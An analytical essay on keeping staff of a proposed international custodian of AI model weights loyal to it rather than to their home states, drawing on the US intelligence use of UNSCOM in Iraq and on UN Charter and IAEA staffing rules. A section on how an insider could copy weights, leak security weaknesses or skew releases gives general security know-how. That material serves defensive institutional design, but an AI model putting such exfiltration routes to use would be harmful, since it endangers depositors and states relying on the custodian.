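# Keeping the staff of an international AI weight custodian independent of their home states, with the lessons of UNSCOM

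## Why the loyalty of staff matters to an international custodian of AI weights

An international custodian of AI weights would be an organisation, founded by several states, that stores copies of trained AI models and hands them over only on agreed conditions. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. The company or state that places weights with the custodian is the depositor, and a release means handing over or unlocking the weights. The custodian's staff would all be nationals of some state (their home state), which might badly want a copy of the weights or want to keep them from somebody else.

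No international custodian of AI weights exists. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) covers the international AI bodies that met or took shape in mid-2026. It lists the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a 40-member UN scientific panel, a commission that includes both company chiefs and heads of state, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed. It does not describe any of them as holding weights. There are, however, proposals for a custodian, and older organisations whose staff faced the same pull between employer and country.

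The most relevant of those organisations are the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UNSCOM inspected and disarmed Iraq from 1991 until the UN replaced it in December 1999. Earlier that year, newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government and army. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and may itself hold nuclear material, which makes it the closest existing equivalent to a weight custodian.

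### What a copy gives its holder

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an automated training process sets a model's hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The finished model consists of these weights and a comparatively small amount of software. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly another word for weights). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk.

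Producing a model's weights is expensive. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) studies what the export controls of 2026 mean for countries without a leading AI developer. It cites estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for training one frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), and projections of one to three billion for the models of late 2027. It puts the cost of computers to run a model for a government's sensitive work at tens to low hundreds of millions. A thief therefore avoids the larger cost of training, and does not need the years of laboratory know-how that money alone does not buy, but still needs the computers. According to the paper, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, so a stolen copy is probably worth most to states that already have a great deal of computing power.

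A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, and its holder can do things with it that a paying customer cannot. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many of the limits on what a deployed model will do are in the weights, and an adversary who obtains them could remove those limits and redistribute the model. The copy also cannot be recalled. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes this point about weights that developers publish deliberately and can no longer control. A state that stole weights in secret would more likely keep them to itself, but the depositor would find them just as hard to recover.

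Unlike gold, or the nuclear material that the IAEA may hold, AI weights can be stolen without anything going missing. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing the store or counting the cylinders. Someone who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checked the store the next morning would find every file. Recovering a stolen disk would not undo the theft the way recovering uranium would, because the thief might have kept another copy.

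The loss from a leak shrinks with time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that progress in algorithms alone halves the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, and that a model which cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. A leak therefore hurts the depositor most in the model's first year or so. Unfortunately, models that new are also the ones people would want a custodian to hold.

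### Why states might want a third party to hold weights

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter required the company to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. A second letter on 26 June exempted those employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions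 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

The nineteen-day shutdown left foreign politicians worried about depending on AI that others control. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) records the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe comparing AI to electricity and warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, objected to building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The worry persisted in October, when Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing *The Telegraph*, reported that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then changed its mind. In the same week, Conner (2026), in *The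 Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, observed that the administration had still not published its framework for such models, and that outsiders could not tell whether it ruled out sharing them with foreign governments.

All this is good evidence that access to a foreign model can be revoked, but weaker evidence that states need a custodian. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, build their own capacity to run models, keep copies of openly published weights and pool resources regionally, but they do not recommend a custodian. A custodian could add a copy of a closed model, whose weights the developer does not publish, held where the producing state's order would not apply. A country that had lost access could then apply to the custodian for a release.

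The arrangement would depend on the producing state's consent from the start. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May, but the underlying legal authority survived, and Commerce used it in June 2026. Washington could presumably forbid an American company to deposit its weights, and it might also try to undo a deposit already made. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets for others, as a way for the United States to bind itself. It says that an aggressive United States with powerful AI might be able to steal its assets back. It would hardly need to steal back weights, since the depositor would normally keep the original and the United States would only have to stop the custodian from releasing its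 copy.

A second, opposite reason to want weights in neutral hands is to stop a model from spreading. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that nobody can use them outside approved settings unless an oversight body grants the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a related measure, confining weights to a few sites whose security against insiders another party can check. A custodian serving this purpose would mostly be refusing requests for access.

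In either version, the founders would be trusting the staff more than the treaty. An American company would deposit its best model only if it believed that no employee would carry a copy to Beijing or Paris, and a French ministry would rely on the deposit only if it believed that no American employee could stall the release until the emergency had passed. The June directive adds a complication because it applied by nationality, even to Anthropic's own staff. Under a similar rule, most of a multinational custodian's workforce would count as foreign persons in the United States, and the custodian would need an exemption before its engineers could handle an American model.

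### What the staff would do

The first job is to receive the weights. A digital fingerprint of the file, computed before and after the transfer, would show that nothing had changed on the way, but not that the file was the promised model rather than an older or damaged one. Someone would have to load the weights and test them to check that, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them, unless the hardware keeps them encrypted even while the model runs. Developers also replace their models often, so staff would have to repeat this work with each new deposit to keep the custodian's holdings current.

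The staff must then guard the weights they have received. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no AI company had yet reached even the third level, at which a defender can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites another RAND finding, that preventing theft by a determined state may be impossible without a government's help. An American company can turn to its own government, but an international custodian would have to choose which government to ask, and any government it chose might itself try to steal the weights.

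The custodian would keep the weights encrypted, and someone would have to look after the keys. A key is much smaller than the file it unlocks, and short enough to write on a slip of paper. The custodian could divide it among several holders. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a proposal to distribute parts of the encrypted weights themselves among founding states.

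Other employees would maintain the machines by replacing disks, installing updates, and letting contractors in and out. The work is dull, but it gives them very wide access. Hardware may one day reduce how much the custodian has to trust them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such scheme from the vendor OPAQUE, but the scheme's public demonstration ran on synthetic evidence, not on real chips.

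Last, lawyers and technical assessors have to judge whether the conditions for a release are met, which is much less mechanical than it sounds.

### How an employee could serve a home state

Copying the weights is the most obvious betrayal and the hardest to carry out. The employee needs either the unencrypted model, which exists only while somebody is testing or releasing it, or both the encrypted file and the key. A technician could take the file in March and a colleague could supply the key in June. The file is 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to send over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second, and about 260 days over a line that the custodian had throttled to one megabit a second. Sending it should therefore leave a record of heavy traffic, unless the same employee also keeps the logs. Carrying it out on a disk leaves no such record, so the custodian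 has to rely on searching staff and counting its disks.

Passing on confidential information is far easier than stealing weights, and much of it would be seen by staff who never handle a key. Depositors would have to tell the custodian things their rivals would pay to know, such as how a model is built and what dangerous abilities it showed in testing. Other states' requests are sensitive too, since a government that asks quietly about a release reveals that it expects to lose access. The custodian also has weak points of its own, such as a site with older locks, software waiting for an update, or an employee in debt. An employee who described these to a home intelligence service would make a later theft possible without touching the weights, and investigators might find nothing that led back to the employee, because a conversation over dinner leaves no log.

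Finally, an employee could speed up or block a release, but only with a part in the decision or a key needed to carry it out. Suppose that a custodian had held Fable 5 in June 2026, under a rule that allied countries would receive the weights if Washington cut off their access without good cause. The assessors would have had a letter that, by Anthropic's account, gave no specifics of the national security concern. Anthropic maintained that the technique that prompted the order had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. Woodward and Rogoyski relay reports of a more serious problem, a bypass that exposed the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code. Honest assessors could have disagreed for weeks about how serious the concern was. An official who wanted to help Washington needed only to keep asking for better evidence until 1 July, when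 access returned and the decision was no longer needed. An official from one of the countries that had lost access could have judged the condition met on the first weekend, and nobody could have taken the weights back once they were released.

Skewed releases would probably be the hardest of these acts to prove, though copying the weights would do more damage in a single night. Skewed releases would leave plenty of written evidence in minutes, memoranda and votes, but it would all look like ordinary work, because a biased judgement reads much like a cautious one.

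### Who the staff could be

The risk depends partly on who employs the staff. International civil servants work for an international organisation, draw their salary from it and answer to it alone. Seconded staff are government employees who serve in an international organisation and are due to return to their government afterwards. Gratis personnel are people a government lends to an organisation while continuing to pay them.

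These labels indicate who can reward or punish a staff member. A seconded official's next promotion will come from a ministry at home, and a government that pays a lent expert can bring that expert home by stopping the pay. The labels don't establish where anyone's loyalty lies, since a career official may feel strongly for their country and a lent engineer may be scrupulous.

A custodian would still be tempted to use staff lent by governments. Most people who know how to protect weights against a state work for AI companies or governments, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe research-level AI staff as scarce and very highly paid. A new international body on a public budget would struggle to hire them, and governments would gladly lend it some. UNSCOM needed rare skills quickly and depended on people and equipment that governments lent.

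## How US intelligence used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, in the resolution that set the terms for ending the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and every missile with a range above 150 kilometres, and the Council would keep an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq complied. UNSCOM handled the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and helped the IAEA with the nuclear programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *IRAQ*, inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, copy documents, take photographs and install monitoring equipment.

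Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, expected a short technical job because Iraq stood to earn billions of dollars a year from oil by cooperating. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he dated his first doubts to May 1991, when he visited a known chemical weapons plant with a team and saw the remains of freshly burned papers. A month later, Iraqi guards opened fire as inspectors chased a convoy of trucks leaving a suspected nuclear site. Ekéus had recruited scientists to check Iraq's list of its weapons, and he now needed people who could find what Iraq had left off it.

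### Borrowed people and equipment

Few countries had the weapons experts UNSCOM needed. In an earlier interview, Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), Ekéus recalled that six or seven countries supplied almost all his biological weapons experts, and that experts on long-range missiles came only from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. He also wrote to many governments asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and in the first round only the United States replied. Governments also lent UNSCOM its expensive equipment. Its helicopters came from Germany and later from Chile, and its high-altitude photographs came from an American U-2 spy plane, whose American pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command.

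UNSCOM's leaders knew that many of its experts worked for intelligence services at home. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who joined UNSCOM in September 1991, explained why in Frontline's *what UNSCOM Achieved*. The UN has no centre for interpreting spy-plane photographs, he said, so it has to borrow people from governments, and the people who do this for a living work in intelligence. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus in July 1997, said in Frontline's *richard butler* that some 40 or 50 countries helped UNSCOM and that their weapons experts often came from defence, scientific or intelligence agencies.

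Each expert signed a contract with UNSCOM, but its two chairmen described the contract's effect differently. Ekéus said experts promised to report only to him, to take no instructions from their governments and not to inform them about the work. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekéus, who might release an inspection report with the sensitive names deleted. He admitted that some experts probably talked anyway, and regarded that as a breach. Butler described a promise not to pass information to unauthorised people while working for UNSCOM, and he assumed that experts of every nationality briefed their governments once they got home. Similarly, an unnamed senior American official told reporters in January 1999 that Americans on UNSCOM teams did not report separately to Washington but that officials debriefed them afterwards. On Butler's account, a government only had to wait for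 its expert's tour to end. A weight custodian that hired engineers for two years at a time would have the same problem unless its contracts still bound them after they left, and even then it would depend on their home states not to ask.

Ekéus had faced a cruder form of the problem in 1991, when the American team leaders on one of the first controversial inspections reported their findings directly to Washington. In *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, a *Washington Post* article, Gellman (1999) quoted Ekéus as saying that he had reacted very strongly and that "we stopped it". The claim that it stopped is Ekéus's own, and he could have stopped only the reporting he knew about.

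### The scanner operation

UNSCOM began eavesdropping because its inspections kept failing. In July 1992 inspectors surrounded Iraq's agriculture ministry, where they believed the government kept an archive on its weapons programmes. Iraqi officials refused to let them in, crowds pelted their cars, and the Security Council did nothing. The team left after a man tried to stab an inspector through a car window. When inspectors entered the building weeks later, they found no documents. Iraqi agents were also eavesdropping on UNSCOM. Butler recalled surprise inspections where the Iraqi escorts clearly knew the destination in advance. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan and described weapons programmes much larger than Iraq had declared. Ritter said this persuaded Ekéus to authorise plans that had previously seemed too controversial to explain to the Council.

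The plan was code-named Shake the Tree. According to Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), inspectors would arrive unannounced at a sensitive site, the U-2 would photograph whatever the Iraqis tried to move, and other team members would record Iraqi radio traffic. The fullest account of the listening is a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas reposted to a discussion list in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter had suggested that Israeli intelligence provide ordinary commercial scanners and recorders for inspectors to carry, and Ekéus approved the missions in 1996. Frontline says the CIA supplied the listening devices, but the CIA and Israeli intelligence may both have contributed.

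The inspectors intercepted coded messages between the Iraqi units that hid the weapons, including warnings that an inspection team was on its way. They could not use these warnings at the time because someone first had to carry the recordings to government codebreakers in Britain, Israel or the United States. UNSCOM therefore learned how Iraq hid the weapons only after the trucks carrying them had left.

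The units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone who recorded their communications about weapons also recorded those about his security. Ekéus said he explained this to members of the Security Council in early 1997 and warned them that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. American officials later based their whole defence on this overlap.

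The people who ran Shake the Tree worked for different employers. Ritter worked for UNSCOM and planned the inspections with a CIA officer whom he calls "Moe Dobbs", a specialist in covert paramilitary action. According to Ritter, Ekéus knew that Dobbs came from the CIA, but the two of them did not discuss it. Ritter also said that nine officers from the CIA's covert branch were on a team that inspected Special Republican Guard sites in June 1996. That month the United States was backing a coup that relied on Special Republican Guard units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported his suggestion that the team might have orchestrated the coup attempt, and noted that he did not provide proof of all his claims. Ritter told Frontline that he had no direct evidence and had raised the coincidence partly to explain why the Iraqis were suspicious.

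UNSCOM had trouble getting the results of its own operation. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) quoted a memo that Ekéus handed to CIA director John Deutch in September 1996 to complain that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and had so far been denied the data from all of them. Ekéus had approved the missions, and his inspectors had risked carrying the scanners in Iraq, but UNSCOM had no codebreakers.

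In the 2000 interview, Ekéus insisted that the listening had been multinational in his time and led by a country other than the United States. In March 1998, under Butler, the United States took it over. American technicians replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors, which sent the intercepted traffic by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and decodes communications. American officials said they did this because Iraqis might kill an inspector caught with a scanner. Ritter said the United States had pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would control the intelligence the operation produced.

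Control of the eavesdropping did pass to the United States, whatever the motive. According to the article that Klevnas reposted, Israeli codebreakers had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, while the NSA gave partial ones, and only to Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The American government kept the rest, including material that might help it destabilise the Iraqi government, though officials said this had been of little use. Some UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that American officials arranged for them to visit the NSA and inspect the raw material. Ritter lost all access. American officials cited his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had passed secrets to Israel. He resigned in August 1998 and said that the United States had cut UNSCOM off from crucial intelligence.

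### The camera-relay operation

American intelligence agencies ran a separate eavesdropping operation inside UNSCOM's camera network, and neither Ekéus nor Butler approved it. UNSCOM had used video cameras to monitor Iraqi factories and research centres since May 1993, eventually at more than 300 sites. Inspectors had to drive to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The US government lent technicians to build and maintain the stations.

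According to Gellman, the technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the relay stations, put some of the stations near important points in the Iraqi army's communications, and intercepted ordinary traffic between commanders and their troops. The system's main designer worked for US military intelligence, and at least two other technicians belonged to the CIA's clandestine service. The intercepts were very useful to American military planners but did not help UNSCOM. One inspector remarked that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

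The technicians were officially there for the cameras, but unnamed American officials told Gellman the real reason was that US intelligence agencies wanted a source of their own. The United States was already getting intercepts through Shake the Tree, but it shared that channel with a multinational body that might not last. The officials also said they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, and had judged discovery unlikely enough and the stakes in Iraq high enough to justify the risk.

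Gellman's sources said that the CIA told one person at the top of UNSCOM, its American deputy chairman, Duelfer, so that he could help ensure that headquarters staff did not get in the way. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. If the sources were right, UNSCOM's second most senior official kept a secret from his chairman on behalf of his home state, a plain failure of loyalty to the organisation. He would have needed to know which questions to discourage, but he would not have needed any technical skill.

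But another American, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force, clashed repeatedly with the designer. Moore was UNSCOM's director of operations, and the designer told UNSCOM very little about a series of "maintenance" trips he made between September 1995 and June 1996. The US government eventually recalled Moore, and Gellman implies that the quarrel was the reason. Whatever the reason, the government that had sent the designer could also remove the officer who was questioning him.

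Ritter's account falls somewhere between Duelfer's and Moore's. He told Frontline that he once found activity under UNSCOM's auspices that looked to him like American intelligence collection without Ekéus's approval. When he raised it with Duelfer, Duelfer advised him to stop digging because he was getting into national security matters and would end up in trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a memorandum recording his concern and took it no further. He conceded that a true UNSCOM official would perhaps have gone to Ekéus. "But I'm American, above all else," he said. Ritter was by most accounts one of UNSCOM's most committed inspectors, and had quarrelled with the CIA for years on its behalf. If he did not report a suspected American operation to his Swedish chairman, a custodian should probably not expect ordinary employees to report their compatriots.

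Members of UNSCOM's technical staff who had not been told of the operation detected short bursts of radio transmission from the ground whenever an American U-2 flew over, but could not identify the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions, and told Tehran that the Americans might be running an eavesdropping operation out of the UN's headquarters in the city. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the NSA for an explanation but did not get one. Iran and Britain therefore had grounds for suspicion nearly two years before the chairman of UNSCOM read about the operation in a newspaper, and neither government seems to have told him.

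### What was admitted, reported and denied

The scanner operation is well established, because American officials confirmed it. The *Washington Post* had described Shake the Tree in October 1998, but withheld the operational details at the American government's request. On 6 January 1999 the *Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States listen to Iraq's security services. The government first said that it had received intelligence through the inspectors as a by-product of their work (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). James Rubin, the State Department spokesman, denied that Americans had ever gathered intelligence together with UNSCOM staff "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko pointed out that his wording did not rule out an operation that had a lawful purpose and also produced information useful for undermining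 the regime. By 8 January officials had confirmed that the equipment was installed, that communications were intercepted and that only the relevant part was shared with UNSCOM.

Butler's denials are harder to interpret. He told a news conference that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody, which is defensible if he meant, as it seems he did, that he had accepted help only for disarmament. But according to UN accounts in the *Post*, he also told aides of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, that he knew of no eavesdropping under cover of inspections. That is hard to reconcile with the American statement, two days later, that he was one of only two people at UNSCOM allowed to see the intercepts.

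Annan's position was also unclear. His confidants told Gellman that he had evidence against UNSCOM that he considered convincing, but his spokesman said he had no evidence of any kind. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999) noted that he also disclaimed responsibility, saying that UNSCOM answered to the Security Council and that he had no operational oversight of it. Some of his advisers said he wanted Butler to go but did not want an open quarrel with the United States. Their leaks may have been part of a campaign against Butler, so they deserve somewhat less weight.

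The evidence for the camera-relay operation is thinner, though still fairly good. Gellman's article of 2 March relied on unnamed US government employees and on documents describing the operation. No official confirmed it on the record in any of the accounts from 1999. On 23 February a State Department spokesman had dismissed charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM as fit only for Saddam Hussein's propaganda. After Gellman put his findings to the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department, all four declined to repeat a categorical denial. A White House spokesman told CBS News that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM uninformed. Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Annan, Butler and Ekéus all denied having known of such an operation. Their denials are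 consistent with the operation having existed, since by Gellman's account nobody had told them about it.

Ekéus did not believe it at first. He told Gellman that the relay stations stood in the open, that Iraqi technicians took them apart all the time, and that they would have noticed anything that did not belong. He knew the stations, and his objection is reasonable, but it isn't decisive, because a relay station is full of radio equipment and an extra antenna would not be very surprising. By the Frontline broadcast in late April, he was calling the operation wrong and "a fatal lack of judgment".

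A year later, in the Yale-UN Oral History interview, Ekéus retreated a little, saying he did not know whether the reports were true and that the operation was "stupid beyond belief" if it took place. He also said one person had broken his trust and tried to organise something undercover, and he placed the matter mostly in his successor's time. But Gellman dates all of the designer's trips to Ekéus's own term. Either Ekéus had a different episode in mind or he misremembered in his own favour.

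Butler told Frontline that he knew what he had approved and refused, but could not know whether others had been "piggy-backing" on UNSCOM without telling him. According to Gellman, he said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

Ritter's 1999 book, *Endgame*, adds less than his interviews. The Nation's *Whistleblower's Trill on Iraq* complained that it played down the covert activities he had exposed. His memorandum to Duelfer is suggestive and matches Gellman's claim that Duelfer knew something, but Ritter refused to confirm or deny the camera-relay story and said he might have been mistaken about what he saw. Ekéus (2023), in *Iraq Disarmed*, devotes one chapter to the partnership with Israel and another to UNSCOM's end. The camera-relay operation very probably happened, since American officials explained their reasons for it to Gellman and the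 government stopped denying it, but it is less certain that Duelfer was told about it.

### Whether the material guided the December 1998 air strikes

On 16 December 1998 American and British forces began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on Iraq. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the newspaper reports of 6 January included a claim that intelligence gained through UNSCOM had helped to choose the targets. This was the most damaging of the charges, because an inspectorate that supplies an attacker with targets is no longer neutral. Ekéus recalled a similar accusation from 1995 or 1996, when a Russian newspaper said that UNSCOM was advising the United States on what to bomb. He protested to the Russians, and they retracted the story.

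Ritter offered the most specific evidence. At a military briefing he saw a photograph of Special Republican Guard barracks in Tikrit. He said nobody had known about the barracks before his team inspected them. The bombs had hit the two places on the site where the commander and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards slept. He argued that only someone who had been inside could have known where those were, so the planners must have used his team's work.

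Butler strongly doubted it. He told Frontline that the Pentagon had a vast range of sources, and that he would be surprised if it had relied on any one of them for something as serious as a target. He added that he did not know, and thought Ritter didn't either. His point weakens Ritter's argument but doesn't refute it. Satellites can find a barracks but can't easily show which building the commander sleeps in, though a defector could reveal that.

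The target list is consistent with both accounts. The Arms Control Association observed that it notably omitted suspected chemical and biological production plants. William Cohen, the defence secretary, said planners had spared sites where civilians also worked. Whatever the reason, a campaign that bombed Saddam's guards and spared suspected weapons plants would have made more use of what UNSCOM had learned about the guards than about the weapons. But American planners had their own reasons to watch the guards and could do so without UNSCOM.

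The planners may not have needed intercepts, although much of the argument at the time was about whether they had used them. American officials acknowledged that they debriefed Americans who came back from UNSCOM, and an inspector who had walked through the barracks could have described the layout from memory. Ritter's claim is plausible, and perhaps more likely true than not, but he inferred it from where the bombs fell, and nobody has produced a planning document that cites UNSCOM as a source. It is even less certain that the hidden antennas contributed, because officials told Gellman that the United States had abandoned them before UNSCOM left Iraq, though earlier intercepts could still have informed the plans.

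### The Amorim panel and the end of UNSCOM

The inspections had stopped before the public knew about either operation in any detail. Iraq banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October. Butler reported in December that Iraq was still refusing inspections it had promised to allow, and UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff on 16 December, just before the bombing. After the bombing, but before the reports of 6 January 1999, Iraq said it would not even discuss the inspectors' return until the Council had lifted sanctions.

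On 30 January the Security Council set up a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador to the UN, to recommend how to restart monitoring in Iraq. Eleven of its twenty members, including Duelfer, came from UNSCOM, and three came from the IAEA. Gellman's article on the camera relays came out between the panel's two sessions, in late February and late March.

The panel's report, Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, concluded that UNSCOM and the IAEA had eliminated the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons. UNSCOM had, for instance, accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had imported. The panel proposed to continue with a "renovated UNSCOM" with a clear UN identity. It wanted the UN to employ more of the staff directly, limit its use of "cost-free" (gratis) personnel, and treat all appointees as international civil servants, bound by the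 UN Charter's rule on independence. The panel would let governments keep supplying intelligence, but it wanted the flow to be one way and the monitoring system to be used only for purposes the Council had set. Springer read the passages on staffing and on the purpose of monitoring as a response to the spying reports.

The recommendations on equipment address the problem with the camera relays less well than they seem to. The panel wanted UNSCOM to buy its monitoring technology independently, which would have helped, and to have "suitably qualified personnel" maintain it. The man who designed the relays was highly qualified, and a former supervisor called him a brilliant engineer. But he also had another employer, and nobody at UNSCOM who understood his equipment had the authority to make him explain it.

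In December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, with France, Russia and China abstaining. It replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which had stricter rules on who could pay its staff and on dealings with intelligence services. According to the Washington Institute, the resolution also gave the Council a much larger role in managing the new body. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

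People who took part in UNSCOM disagree about why it ended. David Kay, an American who led some of the first inspections, told Frontline that Iraq had undermined UNSCOM and that Ritter had effectively ended it by talking about intelligence. Ritter replied that Iraq had behaved the same way for seven years without ending it. He put more weight on the American policy of keeping sanctions whatever Iraq did, and on Butler's readiness to let the United States decide which inspections went ahead. Ekéus thought that UNSCOM collapsed for political reasons once the Council's permanent members stopped backing it together. Two outside assessments, the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999) and one by the Acronym Institute, attribute its end to the December bombing.

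The order of events supports the outside assessments. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors since 1991, years before any eavesdropping began, so the spying cannot have caused the obstruction. If anything, the obstruction led UNSCOM to take up eavesdropping. Russia and China were calling for Butler's removal after the air strikes, and France, Russia and China had wanted to ease sanctions for years, partly because of oil contracts and old debts. Without the *Post*'s reporting, Iraq would still have kept the inspectors out, and three of the Council's five permanent members would still have wanted Butler replaced.

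The revelations mattered more to what came next. They proved that an accusation Iraq had been making for years was partly true, which made it very hard to argue for sending the same organisation back. They also strengthened the case for an inspectorate that did not rely on officials lent by governments. France was already asking for one by early January, and after March the case hardly needed making. By then the Clinton administration, which had been UNSCOM's most consistent supporter on the Council, was no longer insisting that UNSCOM itself carry out the inspections.

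## What the UN Charter and the IAEA Statute require of staff and of states

The Amorim panel wanted everyone at UNSCOM to follow the rule on independence in Article 100 of the UN Charter. One paragraph of the article applies to the UN's staff and the other to its member states. The IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, repeats both and adds a duty of secrecy. A custodian could copy much of this wording, but parts of it would not have covered what happened in Iraq.

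### Instructions and influence

Article 100(1) of the UN Charter forbids the secretary-general and the staff to "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority in performing their duties. They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials "responsible only to the Organization".

The ban on instructions does not cover passing on information, and it applies only to the performance of official duties. An official who hands a document to an embassy unasked has taken no instructions. In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet UN officials who were trying to obtain US Navy documents on anti-submarine warfare, and one of them worked in human resources. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, a legal study of how international officials lose their independence, points out that a human resources officer who steals naval secrets takes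 no outside instructions about human resources. He therefore classes spying mainly as disloyalty. A custodian's network engineer who copied weights for a home state could use the same argument as a defence, since the home state would not have told the engineer how to run the network.

The duty to avoid actions that reflect on an official's position would cover both thefts, but it is vague enough to cover much else. A United Nations survey of practice under Article 100 in the later 1980s describes an official who circulated a government's unofficial draft proposal to colleagues without telling them where it came from. The secretary-general censured him for letting himself become an unauthorised channel between a delegation and the Secretariat, not for obeying the delegation. The official contested the censure, but it shows how widely a secretary-general could read the article.

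Under Article 100(2) of the UN Charter, every member state promises to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and not to seek to influence how they carry them out. Hinting that a helpful official can expect a good job at home counts as seeking influence, just as giving instructions does. A state breaks the promise by trying, even if the official refuses, and it owes the same restraint towards foreign officials as towards its own nationals. Only members make this promise, so if the United States or China did not join a custodian, it would not be bound, though some of its nationals might still work there.

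### Competence before nationality

Article 101 of the UN Charter makes efficiency, competence and integrity the paramount consideration in hiring, with due regard to recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible. Hammarskjöld (1961), then the UN's secretary-general, argued in his Oxford lecture *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* that the drafters deliberately ranked competence above geography and never meant geographical spread to give governments political representation on the staff. A custodian with the same rule could turn down a government's candidate without owing that government a post.

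Article VII.D of the IAEA Statute keeps this order but adds due regard to the contributions of members. A custodian should probably omit that clause. Its largest contributors would be the states whose companies deposit the best models, and the clause would give them a claim to more of the posts from which an official could interfere with a release. If the custodian wants people of several nationalities to hold its keys, it will need a mixed staff anyway, but it can defend the mix as a security measure and still reject weak candidates.

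### Secrets and guards

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute follows Article 100 closely. One difference is that it bans instructions from "any source external to the Agency", where the Charter refers to governments and other authorities. The Statute's wording clearly covers companies, which may not count as authorities under the Charter. This would matter to a custodian whose engineers had come from the AI companies that deposit weights and might hope to return to them.

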